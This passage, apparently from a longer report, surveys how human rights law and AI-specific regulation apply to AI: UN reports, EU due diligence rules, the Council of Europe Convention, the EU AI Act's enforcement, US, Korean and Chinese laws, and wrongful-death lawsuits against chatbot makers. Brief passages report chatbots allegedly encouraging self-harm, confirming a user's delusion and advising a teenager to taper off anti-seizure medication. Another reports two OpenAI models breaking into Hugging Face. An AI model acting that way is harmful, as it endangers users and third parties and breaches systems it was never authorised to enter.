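In 2025 two UN bodies reported on how the Guiding Principles apply to AI. One was the UN human rights office, whose report (A/HRC/59/32) covered technology companies. According to *United Nations*, by the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, the office asked governments to require due diligence throughout the life of an AI system and to ensure effective remedies. It asked companies to set up complaint procedures and investors to favour businesses that respect rights. It also drew attention to the people who prepare data for AI, often in exploitative conditions. Debates about deployment can easily overlook these workers because the harm to them comes before any product exists.

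The working group on business and human rights examined governments and businesses that use AI they did not develop. Its UN Human Rights Council report, A/HRC/59/53, drew on written evidence from more than 75 governments, companies, civil society groups and academics. The report focuses on narrow AI, so its findings apply only partly to general-purpose models.

The working group found that public buyers often know much less about AI than the sellers do, and have little time to question the sellers' claims. Because only a few large companies develop AI, a public agency can also become tied to one supplier. Statements of principle won't remove these practical obstacles to due diligence. A public employment service can hardly assess the CV tool's effect on older applicants if the software firm won't hand over the test results and nobody on the staff could interpret them.

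The group also complained that when a deployer has finished the rights impact assessment required by the EU's AI Act, it has no clear rule for deciding which results should stop the project. This complaint holds up better than the group's broader claim that current legislation "does not set absolute limits", which is too strong because the same report acknowledges that the Act bans some systems. The group's members later named possible limits, including on real-time remote facial recognition, mass surveillance and predictive policing. They added, in a statement on ReliefWeb, that "Businesses cannot outsource their human rights responsibilities".

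A proposal in the Human Rights Council's debate on the report would probably help the rejected applicant more than any of this. According to GCHRAGD's *Working Group on Transnational Corporations* (2025), the working group called for "shifting the burden of proof to AI providers". An applicant who has to prove discrimination needs evidence held by the employer, the software firm and the model's provider. If the burden moved, they would have to show that the tool had treated her fairly, and a company that had never tested it would struggle to do so. Some countries already shift the burden partly in discrimination cases, but usually after the claimant has produced some evidence.

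On 18 June 2026 the UN human rights office published a further report, on what due diligence means for states. Earlier work had focused more on companies, and the office thought governments' obligations needed clarifying. It wanted governments to assess systems continuously and to look for harm that builds up across a group as well as harm to individuals. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2026), the office also asked governments to remove legal barriers to justice, such as excessive claims of trade secrecy.

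The office's most demanding recommendation is that a government should refrain from deploying a system, or prohibit the use altogether, where it cannot effectively reduce the risks. The office singled out policing, border control, migration, welfare and military uses. The recommendation resembles the if-then rule in a company's safety framework, except that it concerns rights and asks the state to restrain itself. But the office set no numerical threshold, so a welfare ministry that wants to keep its fraud-detection system can always say that one more safeguard will make the risk acceptable.

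Someone outside the ministry therefore has to be able to challenge it. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* reports that OHCHR recommended independent oversight bodies, public registers of government AI systems and a right to contest decisions made with AI. For companies in higher-risk areas, OHCHR called for authorities that could investigate and order independent audits.

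Digital Watch's *UN commissioner calls for human rights-centred digital governance at GANHRI conference* reports that Volker Türk, who runs the office, has also urged national human rights institutions to campaign for mandatory due diligence in designing, developing and deploying AI. These recommendations are voluntary, like the OECD principles, but they are based on treaties that bind governments, which gives campaigners a stronger argument than the OECD principles would.

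### Europe makes due diligence compulsory, for a few

The EU turned the Guiding Principles' central idea into law. Its 2024 Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive requires large companies to look for and address harm to human rights and the environment. Under pressure to cut the cost of regulation, EU legislators narrowed the directive before most of it applied to anyone. The amending directive entered into force on 18 March 2026.

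The 2024 version covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above €450 million. The European Union has raised those limits to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion. Companies based elsewhere are covered if their turnover inside the EU is above €1.5 billion, regardless of how many people they employ, according to JD Supra's *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal*. Google and Microsoft are well over that limit. A European developer such as France's Mistral is not covered unless it has more than 5,000 employees. Most employers who might buy a CV tool are not covered either.

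Even the companies still covered have until 26 July 2029 to comply. The maximum fine is now 3% of worldwide turnover, whereas the earlier version required national governments to set a maximum of at least 5%. Legislators also removed the EU-wide rules under which victims could sue, so an injured person must now rely on national law. If a company is liable under that law for damage caused by a failure of due diligence, the state must ensure that the victim can get full compensation.

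The duty has also become lighter. A company first surveys broadly where harm is most likely, using information it can reasonably obtain and generally without questioning its business partners. It then examines the worst areas more closely. If it takes appropriate steps but still misses a harm, authorities cannot penalise it for that harm under the directive.

*EU CSDDD Finalized*, by the sustainability consultancy BSR, counts discriminatory AI systems among the products whose effects a company must address under the EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive. BSR finds it less clear how far a company must deal with customers' misuse. A model provider would therefore have to address bias in the model itself, but could dispute its responsibility if an employer ignored the instructions and used the model to discriminate.

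National governments have limited room to go further. The directive stops them from imposing wider due diligence duties in general or on an entire sector, but allows duties concerning specific products or services. Under that wording, a country could probably pass a due diligence law for hiring software, but not for the whole AI industry.

### The Council of Europe Convention

The Council of Europe, the 46-state organization that runs the European Court of Human Rights, wrote the first binding international treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature on 5 September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay have signed.

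States that join must keep activities throughout an AI system's life consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must have measures on human dignity, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation. They must also assess and reduce risks, for which the Council of Europe offers a method called HUDERIA, and consider whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

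The articles on remedy would help the rejected applicant most. They require states to ensure that systems that could significantly affect human rights are documented, that affected people can get enough information to contest a decision, and that they can complain to a competent authority. If these articles applied to the CV tool, the applicant could at least find out that software had ranked her.

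A state need not apply the Convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. The Convention does not cover national defence at all. The UN working group objected that these exemptions weaken accountability in some of the riskiest settings. Police use is not automatically exempt, but a government that describes its surveillance of protesters as a matter of national security could use the exemption to avoid the Convention, though it would still be bound by its other human rights treaties.

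The bigger problem for the CV tool is Article 3. The Convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, a state must "address risks and impacts" but may choose how. It can apply the Convention's principles and obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures". Each state announces its choice in a declaration and can change it later.

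Three declarations appear in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, and they would treat the applicant quite differently:

- Norway chose to apply the principles and obligations to private actors, in one sentence without conditions.
- The EU made the same choice but will carry it out "through the implementation of" the AI Act. It added that other EU laws may contribute. In practice the applicant would get whatever those laws already give her, and a company that complies with them has little new to fear.
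- Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" and did not name any. That could mean a law as strict as Norway's approach, or it could mean guidance and a voluntary code, as long as the result fits the Convention's purpose.

So a treaty that its supporters describe as binding can, for a private employer, come down to a government's promise to do something suitable.

The Convention does not bind anyone yet. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU had ratified it on 15 May 2026. On 23 October, the Dutch database listed 21 signatories, and the EU's was still the only ratification. Norway, Ukraine, Britain and the United States had signed but not ratified.

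To enter into force, the Convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, and then a three-month wait, as EDRM's *From Principles to Practice* (2026) also notes. The EU is not a member of the Council, and none of its 27 countries has signed in its own name, so its ratification counts once. Even if four more states had ratified the day after that October record, the wait would have run into 2027. Websites that describe the Convention as already in force are therefore wrong.

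### Is human rights law too vague, or too old?

Shany's criticism is unusually useful because he wants human rights law to succeed. He argues that most texts on AI and rights do not match the level of detail in human rights treaties. A typical treaty has between ten and thirty substantive articles. Each describes one right, who must respect it and when a government may restrict it. The Covenant's article on free expression, for example, lists the purposes that can justify a restriction.

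The Convention's Article 9 requires "measures to ensure accountability and responsibility" for harmful effects, but lets each state choose the measures. The AI Act instead sets detailed technical rules that often don't identify the right they protect. Shany reports that the Convention's drafters considered adding a detailed list of rights. According to participants in the talks, the drafters dropped the list because they did not think governments would agree to it.

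This complaint applies more to the recent texts than to human rights. The Covenant was general when governments adopted it in 1966, and courts and committees have spent decades making it more exact. Supporters expect the same to happen with AI. Shany is wary of leaving too much of this work to judges and expert bodies, who would be stretching rights written for other purposes. The right to privacy can probably cover a company that trains a model on medical records, but it is harder to find an existing right to have a human rather than a machine decide on a job application.

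One alternative is to write new rights, which many human rights lawyers resist. They fear "rights inflation", in which each added right weakens the others, and they don't want to let governments argue that existing law has a gap. But the law has grown before without obvious damage. In 2006, states adopted a convention applying general rights to the circumstances of people with disabilities, and in 2022 the UN General Assembly recognised a right to a healthy environment.

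Shany also considers case-by-case enforcement "largely ineffective" when AI spreads small harms over a great many people, most of whom never learn of them. Human rights bodies mostly wait for an individual victim to bring a complaint. The June 2026 report's registers, audits and group-level assessments partly address this problem, since none of them depends on a victim coming forward.

The lack of a direct duty on companies is the hardest objection to answer. Shany found that some major AI companies have only very general human rights policies that don't say which rights apply to which products. They also tend not to offer independent complaint procedures. Defenders of human rights law reply that an indirect duty can be just as effective, because a state that takes its treaties seriously will pass a law that binds companies. Most treaties work this way. But the EU's due diligence directive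 shows how much then depends on politics. The number of companies with a legal duty fell sharply between 2024 and 2026, although the Covenant's text did not change.

### A new treaty?

The UN working group reported calls to close the gap with a "universal, enforceable framework", possibly a multilateral treaty. Such a treaty could cover countries that are unlikely to join the Council of Europe's Convention. It could also deal with exports, since the AI Act, as the working group pointed out, lets companies sell systems abroad that they are barred from selling in the EU.

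People whom no single government is keen to protect have the most to gain from international human rights law. *Promoting and Advancing Human Rights in Global AI Ecosystems* (Rutgers AI Ethics Lab, 2025) lists refugees, children and people with disabilities among the groups that AI is particularly likely to harm. A refugee screened by software at a border has no vote in the country that runs the software, and often has no government of her own to complain on her behalf.

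Existing treaties show the obstacles. Europe's negotiators could not agree on a list of rights, even though their governments were fairly like-minded, and their Convention had one ratification after two years. A text that China, Russia and the United States would all accept would probably be vaguer still, and the Trump administration has rejected global governance of AI in any case. Governments have also been working since 2014 on a general treaty on business and human rights, which could settle companies' duties for every industry, but they had not agreed on a text by the end of 2025.

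Shany therefore recommends a more modest international AI bill of human rights, which would start as voluntary soft law. He proposes seven principles after examining issues such as biased algorithms, manipulation, access to AI and contact with human beings. Companies could write the principles into their own policies, and outside reviewers could check whether the companies follow them. He expects the greater detail to help companies that want to comply and to give everyone else clearer grounds for complaint. The bill would still need someone to enforce it.

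## The case for AI-specific laws with a public regulator

Companies that want to respect human rights can already follow the UN Guiding Principles or one of the many voluntary codes, but supporters of AI-specific laws worry about companies that would rather not. Suppose a provider finds that its model gives lower scores to older job applicants, and that fixing this would delay the next release. A voluntary code lets the provider decide whether to fix it, and a rival that skips the work gets to market first. A law reduces that advantage because it binds the rival too.

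Supporters of regulation insist on both an inspector and a serious penalty, and a formula from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) explains why. A company that cares only about money will comply when the chance of a penalty, multiplied by its size, is greater than the cost of complying. If repairing a model costs €20 million and the fine would be €300 million, the company should repair it once it thinks the chance of a fine is above one in fifteen. Without an inspector that chance is close to zero, so even a large fine makes little difference. With a maximum fine of €1 million, even certain detection would not be enough. Real companies also care about their reputation, and many obey the law without making this calculation.

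Most regulators started with non-binding measures. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, contrasts the ethics guidelines and recommendations issued elsewhere with the EU's binding AI Act. The Act is the most complete test so far of AI-specific law with a public regulator.

### How the AI Act sorts AI by use

The Act regulates most AI by how it is used. Its strictest rules are nine outright bans. The European Commission's list includes social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping the internet or CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases. The ninth ban, on tools that make sexual deepfakes or child abuse images, has applied since 2 December 2026. *CHAPTER XII*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the Act's penalty rules, lists the maximum fine for a banned practice as €35 million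 or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

High-risk uses are legal but regulated. Some are safety components of products such as medical devices. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists eight areas for the others: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. The CV-sorting tool is high-risk because it falls under employment.

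The firm that sells the tool will have to manage its risks, check its data for bias, keep logs, make human oversight possible and register the tool in an EU database. The employer will have to follow the firm's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Public bodies and some private ones must also write a fundamental rights impact assessment.

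For most of these uses, though, the provider assesses its own system and declares that it complies, without an outside inspection before the system goes on sale. Among the eight areas, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. A provider can also decide that a system in one of these areas poses no significant risk, as long as it records its reasons and registers the system. It cannot use this exception for a system that profiles people, as a CV sorter normally does.

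The Act is also meant to stop companies from passing responsibility to one another. Under the amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the software firm and the model's provider must agree in writing on the information and technical access the firm needs, and either can be fined for failing to do so. If a firm turns another company's chatbot into a hiring tool, the firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's original provider must then help with documents and testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A usage policy against automated hiring could therefore free the chatbot's provider from having to help, as well as protect applicants.

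The Act's transparency duties apply to a wider group. Providers must design chatbots to tell people they are dealing with AI, and must put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, audio and video. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose it. Gao (2026), in the Chinese-language article *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, gives the example of a shop that uses cameras to read customers' emotions and choose advertisements. The shop must put up a notice, but the Act doesn't require it to let customers refuse.

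All other AI systems are free of these duties. When the European Commission prepared the proposal, it estimated that these systems made up 85% of the total.

### What every model provider must do

Because a general-purpose model has no single use, the Act attaches a separate set of duties to the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 53* text spells out the four that apply to every provider:

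- Technical documentation must describe how the provider trained and tested the model and what the tests found. The AI Office and national authorities can ask to see it.
- A second set of documents goes to businesses that build on the model. It must give the software firm a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable the firm to meet its own duties.
- A copyright policy must identify and respect owners who have reserved their rights against data mining, including by technical means.
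- A public summary must describe the training content in sufficient detail, on a template that the AI Office issued in July 2025, as Clifford Chance's *EU AI Act* (2025) notes.

The documents for businesses matter most to the job applicant, because the software firm needs them to judge whether the model is suitable for use in hiring. But Article 53 does not require the provider to test for age bias. Providers of free and open-source models must still have a copyright policy and provide the summary, but they can skip both sets of documentation unless their model poses systemic risk.

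A software firm that adapts a model to read CVs becomes the model's provider only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model, far more than most firms would use to adapt one.

### The threshold for systemic risk

Article 51 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities behind systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Engineers estimate this figure with a rule of thumb:

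training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that the model learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^25 operations, which is just over the threshold.

The provider must notify the Commission when it knows that a model will cross this threshold, but can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example because of its autonomy, its ability to use tools or its number of business users.

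A company can count operations before releasing a model, and a regulator can check the count. But the count is only loosely related to the model's effect on human rights. A small, cheap model used in thousands of hiring tools could discriminate against more people than a very large one that few employers use.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out four further duties for models with systemic risk. Their providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks across the EU. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its computers against attack.

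Without the reporting duty, a company can choose what to reveal and when. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained in the summer of 2026 that the EU had learned from a company blog post that two OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

### The Code of Practice

Articles 53 and 55 set obligations for providers but give little detail on how to meet them. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies that detail. Independent experts drafted the Code with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter is limited to models with systemic risk.

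Under the safety chapter, a company writes a safety framework much like those leading developers had already adopted voluntarily, but it also gives the AI Office a report by the time it releases the model.

The duties apply even to companies that don't sign the Code. A signatory may rely on the Code to show that it complies, while a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it has found another adequate way to comply. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. In 2025, Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

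If a company follows an official European standard, the regulator presumes that it complies with the duties the standard covers. The European Union's 2026 amendments confirm that signing a code of practice creates no such presumption. Signing may still reduce a company's fine, because the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount.

The Code is less strict about human rights than about weapons. Signatories must always examine four systemic risks: loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also consider risks to fundamental rights, but they have more room to conclude that a particular risk is not systemic, so a provider could follow the Code without ever setting a limit on discrimination.

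### What the AI Office can do to a provider

The Commission formally holds the powers over general-purpose models and entrusts the work to its AI Office, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* explains. The AI Office begins with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, meetings in which its staff ask how a provider assesses and reduces risk. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to go further if talking is not enough:

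1. Request documents and other information. Each request must give a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline. The first went out on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.
2. Evaluate the model directly, if the documents are not enough or a systemic risk needs investigating. The AI Office must first consult the member states' representatives.
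3. Request corrective measures. The Commission can tell a provider to meet its Article 53 duties. It can also tell the provider to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern.
4. Restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This would stop or limit the model's supply in the EU.
5. Impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

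The European Commission can fine a provider that refuses to take a measure, even though the Act uses the word "requesting". The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. The powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

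The 2026 amendments extended the AI Office's role to supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems, its staff can enter business premises, copy records, question employees and seal offices. They can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company obeys. But they can enter premises only in the EU, and an American developer's most important records may well be in California.

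If OpenAI sold its own CV-sorting tool, the AI Office would supervise it, but if a small software firm built the same tool on OpenAI's model, a national authority would supervise the tool and the AI Office only the model. National authorities have been slow to get ready. Gao, citing a briefing by the European Parliament's think tank, reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their contact point.

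Three bodies advise the regulators. The AI Board consists of representatives of the member states. The Scientific Panel is made up of independent experts, who can prompt an evaluation of a model by sending the AI Office a formal alert. The Advisory Forum includes companies, academics and civil society groups, and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency has a permanent seat on it.

On 16 November 2026 the Forum elected two co-chairs, one from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, and one from the Portuguese company Starkdata (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). None of the three bodies can fine a company or stop a model. The Panel probably has the most influence over an individual case, because the AI Office would find it awkward to ignore an alert from the Panel.

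### Which duties apply when

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* reflects the July 2026 amendments, which EU legislators adopted after delays to technical standards and complaints about costs. The last three dates for older models and systems come from the Act's transitional rules.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans, and a duty to support staff's understanding of AI |
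| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over models; most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on sexual deepfake tools; marking of synthetic content by systems already on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the eight areas, including hiring, credit and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
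| 2 August 2027 | Duties on models released before August 2025 |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk rules for older systems that public authorities use |
| 31 December 2030 | Rules for older AI components of the EU's large border and justice databases |

The rules most closely tied to individual rights therefore take effect late. The Act's high-risk rules do not protect a job applicant whom a CV-screening tool rejects in 2026, although Article 53 already covers the model behind the tool.

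She may not have it in 2028 either. A high-risk system already on the market before the rules begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. The European Union clarified in 2026 that the exemption covers further copies of the same type and model. A software firm that starts selling its tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it to new private employers for years, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. But AI products change often, so few firms may want to freeze a design for that long.

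### California, New York, South Korea and China

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. All covered developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, which is less than 0.2% of its annual revenue. The law addresses catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. It does not mention human rights.

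New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it after the signing to follow California's law closely. It covers the same large developers, which must publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office inside the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act does not mention human rights either, so the job applicant would have to rely on other New York laws.

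Congress could take over part of this field. In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, a Republican and a Democrat, circulated a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which includes a section on the "Federalization" of state laws about developing AI models (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026). The draft also proposes that licensed private organisations audit developers, which neither state's law requires. It keeps California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion. It treats a catastrophic risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it, a test based on society's total gain, with no special protection for the people who would bear the harm.

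South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026 and covers much more ordinary AI. It binds companies that develop AI or offer products and services that use it, including foreign companies that affect the Korean market. They must tell people when a product or service uses generative AI. Those responsible for "high-impact" systems, such as those used in hiring and loan decisions, must manage risks, explain results where possible and provide human oversight. Companies should also try to assess a high-impact system's effect on fundamental rights, but they need not complete an assessment. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

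China has no single AI law and regulates general-purpose AI mainly through its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. The Measures bind companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Regulators can issue warnings, order changes or suspend a service, and a serious breach of the separate privacy law can bring a fine of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

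The Chinese measures require providers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, sex, age and other characteristics, and to respect privacy, though they do not mention human rights. On paper, this gives an older applicant more protection than California's law does. But they also require content to uphold "core socialist values", which shows that a strong regulator can enforce limits on free expression too. The case for a public regulator therefore depends on what the law requires the regulator to protect.

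### The objections of rights groups

Rights groups mostly want a stronger AI Act. Uuk reports that in November 2026 civil society organisations were still urging EU leaders to back its full enforcement. They complain that the Act is weakest where governments use AI on people.

The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even when a private company operates them. It bans police from using real-time facial recognition in public, except to search for abduction victims, prevent an imminent terrorist attack or find suspects in certain serious crimes. National law must allow these uses, and they normally need prior approval from a court or independent authority. The ban on predicting crimes covers only predictions based solely on a person's profile or personality. Member states can decide whether and to what extent to fine their own public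 bodies.

Defenders of the Act reply that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The EU's Court of Justice weakened that argument in 2020, when it held that EU privacy law applied to governments that made phone and internet companies keep or hand over data for national security. EU legislators therefore probably had room for a narrower exemption. The defenders' stronger argument is that a government using AI outside the Act must still respect human rights treaties, as Russia's defeat over facial recognition in *Glukhin* illustrates. But a court judgment years after a system is used is no substitute for inspecting it before use.

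Rights groups share the UN working group's objection that companies can still export systems banned in the EU. Amnesty International called this a double standard. It had reported in 2020 that companies in France, Sweden and the Netherlands sold digital surveillance technology to China. EU export control rules can require a licence for some surveillance technology, but they were not written to match the AI Act's list of bans, and governments can still approve individual sales.

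Victims also have a limited part in enforcement. If the rejected applicant complains to a national authority, the authority must take her complaint into account but need not rule on it. She can ask the employer to explain the tool's role in the decision, although she may have to wait until the high-risk rules apply in December 2027. A national equality body may help her more, because it can obtain documents about the tool through the regulator and knows how to recognize evidence of discrimination.

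Since 27 July 2026, consumer organisations have been able to bring collective actions under EU rules over breaches of the Act, but job applicants are not usually consumers. Supporters answer that the Act resembles product safety law, which aims to keep dangerous goods off the market and leaves compensation to other laws. That is a fair description of the design, but it means an AI-specific law needs other laws alongside it to compensate people who are harmed.

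### The objections of companies

Companies complain, with some justification, that the Act requires them to meet standards that do not yet exist. For example, the high-risk rules require a provider to look for bias in its data but, like the OECD principle, set no numerical limit on it. European standards bodies were supposed to turn such duties into technical instructions. The European Union conceded in the amending regulation that the standards were late and that the burden on companies was "heavier than expected". Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also cites the missing standards as a reason for the delay to the high-risk rules.

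Waiting for standards also carries risks for human rights. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that much of the real rule-making would happen in standards bodies, which have little experience with fundamental rights and where industry is well represented. If engineers on a committee decide how much age bias a CV-screening tool may show, they make a political decision that legislators avoided. Companies would gain certainty, but a job applicant might find that the standard permits the treatment she wants to challenge.

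The other complaint is cost, especially for small firms that cannot afford a legal department. EU legislators have partly addressed this by letting small and medium-sized companies use simpler documentation and lowering their maximum fines. In 2026 the EU extended much of this relief to "small mid-cap" firms with fewer than 750 employees. The Commission estimated in its proposal that another 8,250 firms would benefit.

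The amendments also removed a legal obstacle to finding discrimination. To check whether a hiring tool treats ethnic minorities worse, a company may need data on applicants' ethnicity, which EU privacy law tightly restricts. The amendments allow more companies to use such data for this purpose under strict safeguards, but do not require them to check.

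## The case for courts and laws that already exist

Most countries banned companies from deceiving customers, selling dangerous goods or rejecting job applicants because of their ethnicity long before chatbots existed. Supporters of existing law see no reason to excuse AI companies from those duties while governments debate new ones. Unlike the EU's AI Office, courts can also order a company to compensate a victim and give her lawyers internal documents.

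### What a claimant has to prove

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. He had started using ChatGPT as a study aid, according to Tyson & Mendes' *Raine v. OpenAI*, a law firm's summary of the complaint. His parents allege that it came to encourage and even instruct him in self-harm. One of their claims is negligence, which has four parts. They must show that each is more likely true than not:

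1. Duty. OpenAI had to take reasonable care to protect users like Adam from foreseeable harm. His parents say OpenAI's own software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm.
2. Breach. OpenAI took less care than it should have, for example by letting the conversations continue.
3. Causation. The breach was a substantial factor in his death.
4. Damage. His death is not in dispute.

In a product liability claim, plaintiffs prove a defect instead of duty and breach, so the Raines would not have to show that OpenAI was careless. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the Raines use the first test. But they must first persuade the court that a chatbot is a product, rather than a service or a form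 of speech.

In its formal answer of November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death. It said that Adam had thought about suicide for years before using ChatGPT, that the chatbot had told him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

Causation will probably be the hardest part for the parents to prove. With some exceptions, American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a separate act for which nobody else is liable. But a substantial factor need not be the only cause, so an earlier illness does not by itself defeat the claim. The advice to seek help could support either side, since it suggests both that a safeguard worked and that OpenAI's software repeatedly detected a danger. The court has not yet decided duty, defect or causation, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability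 Claims*.

### The private lawsuits

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was an early test of these arguments. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her claims of defective design and failure to warn to proceed, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. The company settled before the court reached the merits, so the case could compensate her family but set no precedent on the merits for later lawsuits.

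The Raines' case is one of twelve against OpenAI that a California court coordinated in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). One judge now handles them together before trial. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five deaths among eight of the cases, of people aged 16 to 48. In August the judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports. This approval helps organise the cases but does not indicate who will win.

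Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October, including one over a 15-year-old's death. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that another family alleges ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping their daughter alive.

Some claimants never used the chatbot. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The lawsuits allege that ChatGPT had confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI tried and failed to halt one of the lawsuits. Like the job applicant in the hiring example, Adams was allegedly harmed by someone else's use of the tool.

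The largest group of such claimants comes from Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia where an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in February 2026. OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025, but she opened another. Victims and their families argue that OpenAI was negligent because it did not report her conversations to the police. Sam Altman, its chief executive, has apologised for not reporting them.

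An apology does not establish a legal duty, and whether a chatbot company has one like that of California therapists, who must take reasonable steps to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens, is unsettled. OpenAI first wants the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits moved to Canada. In September it asked the US court to dismiss them, arguing that Canadian courts are "best suited" to judge questions about local policing, schools and mental health care, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. The choice of country matters to the families because Canada caps damages for pain and suffering. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, says OpenAI walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

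### Nine states against OpenAI

State attorneys general can sue under consumer protection laws. They usually have to show that a company misled the public, which is much easier than proving that a chatbot caused a particular death.

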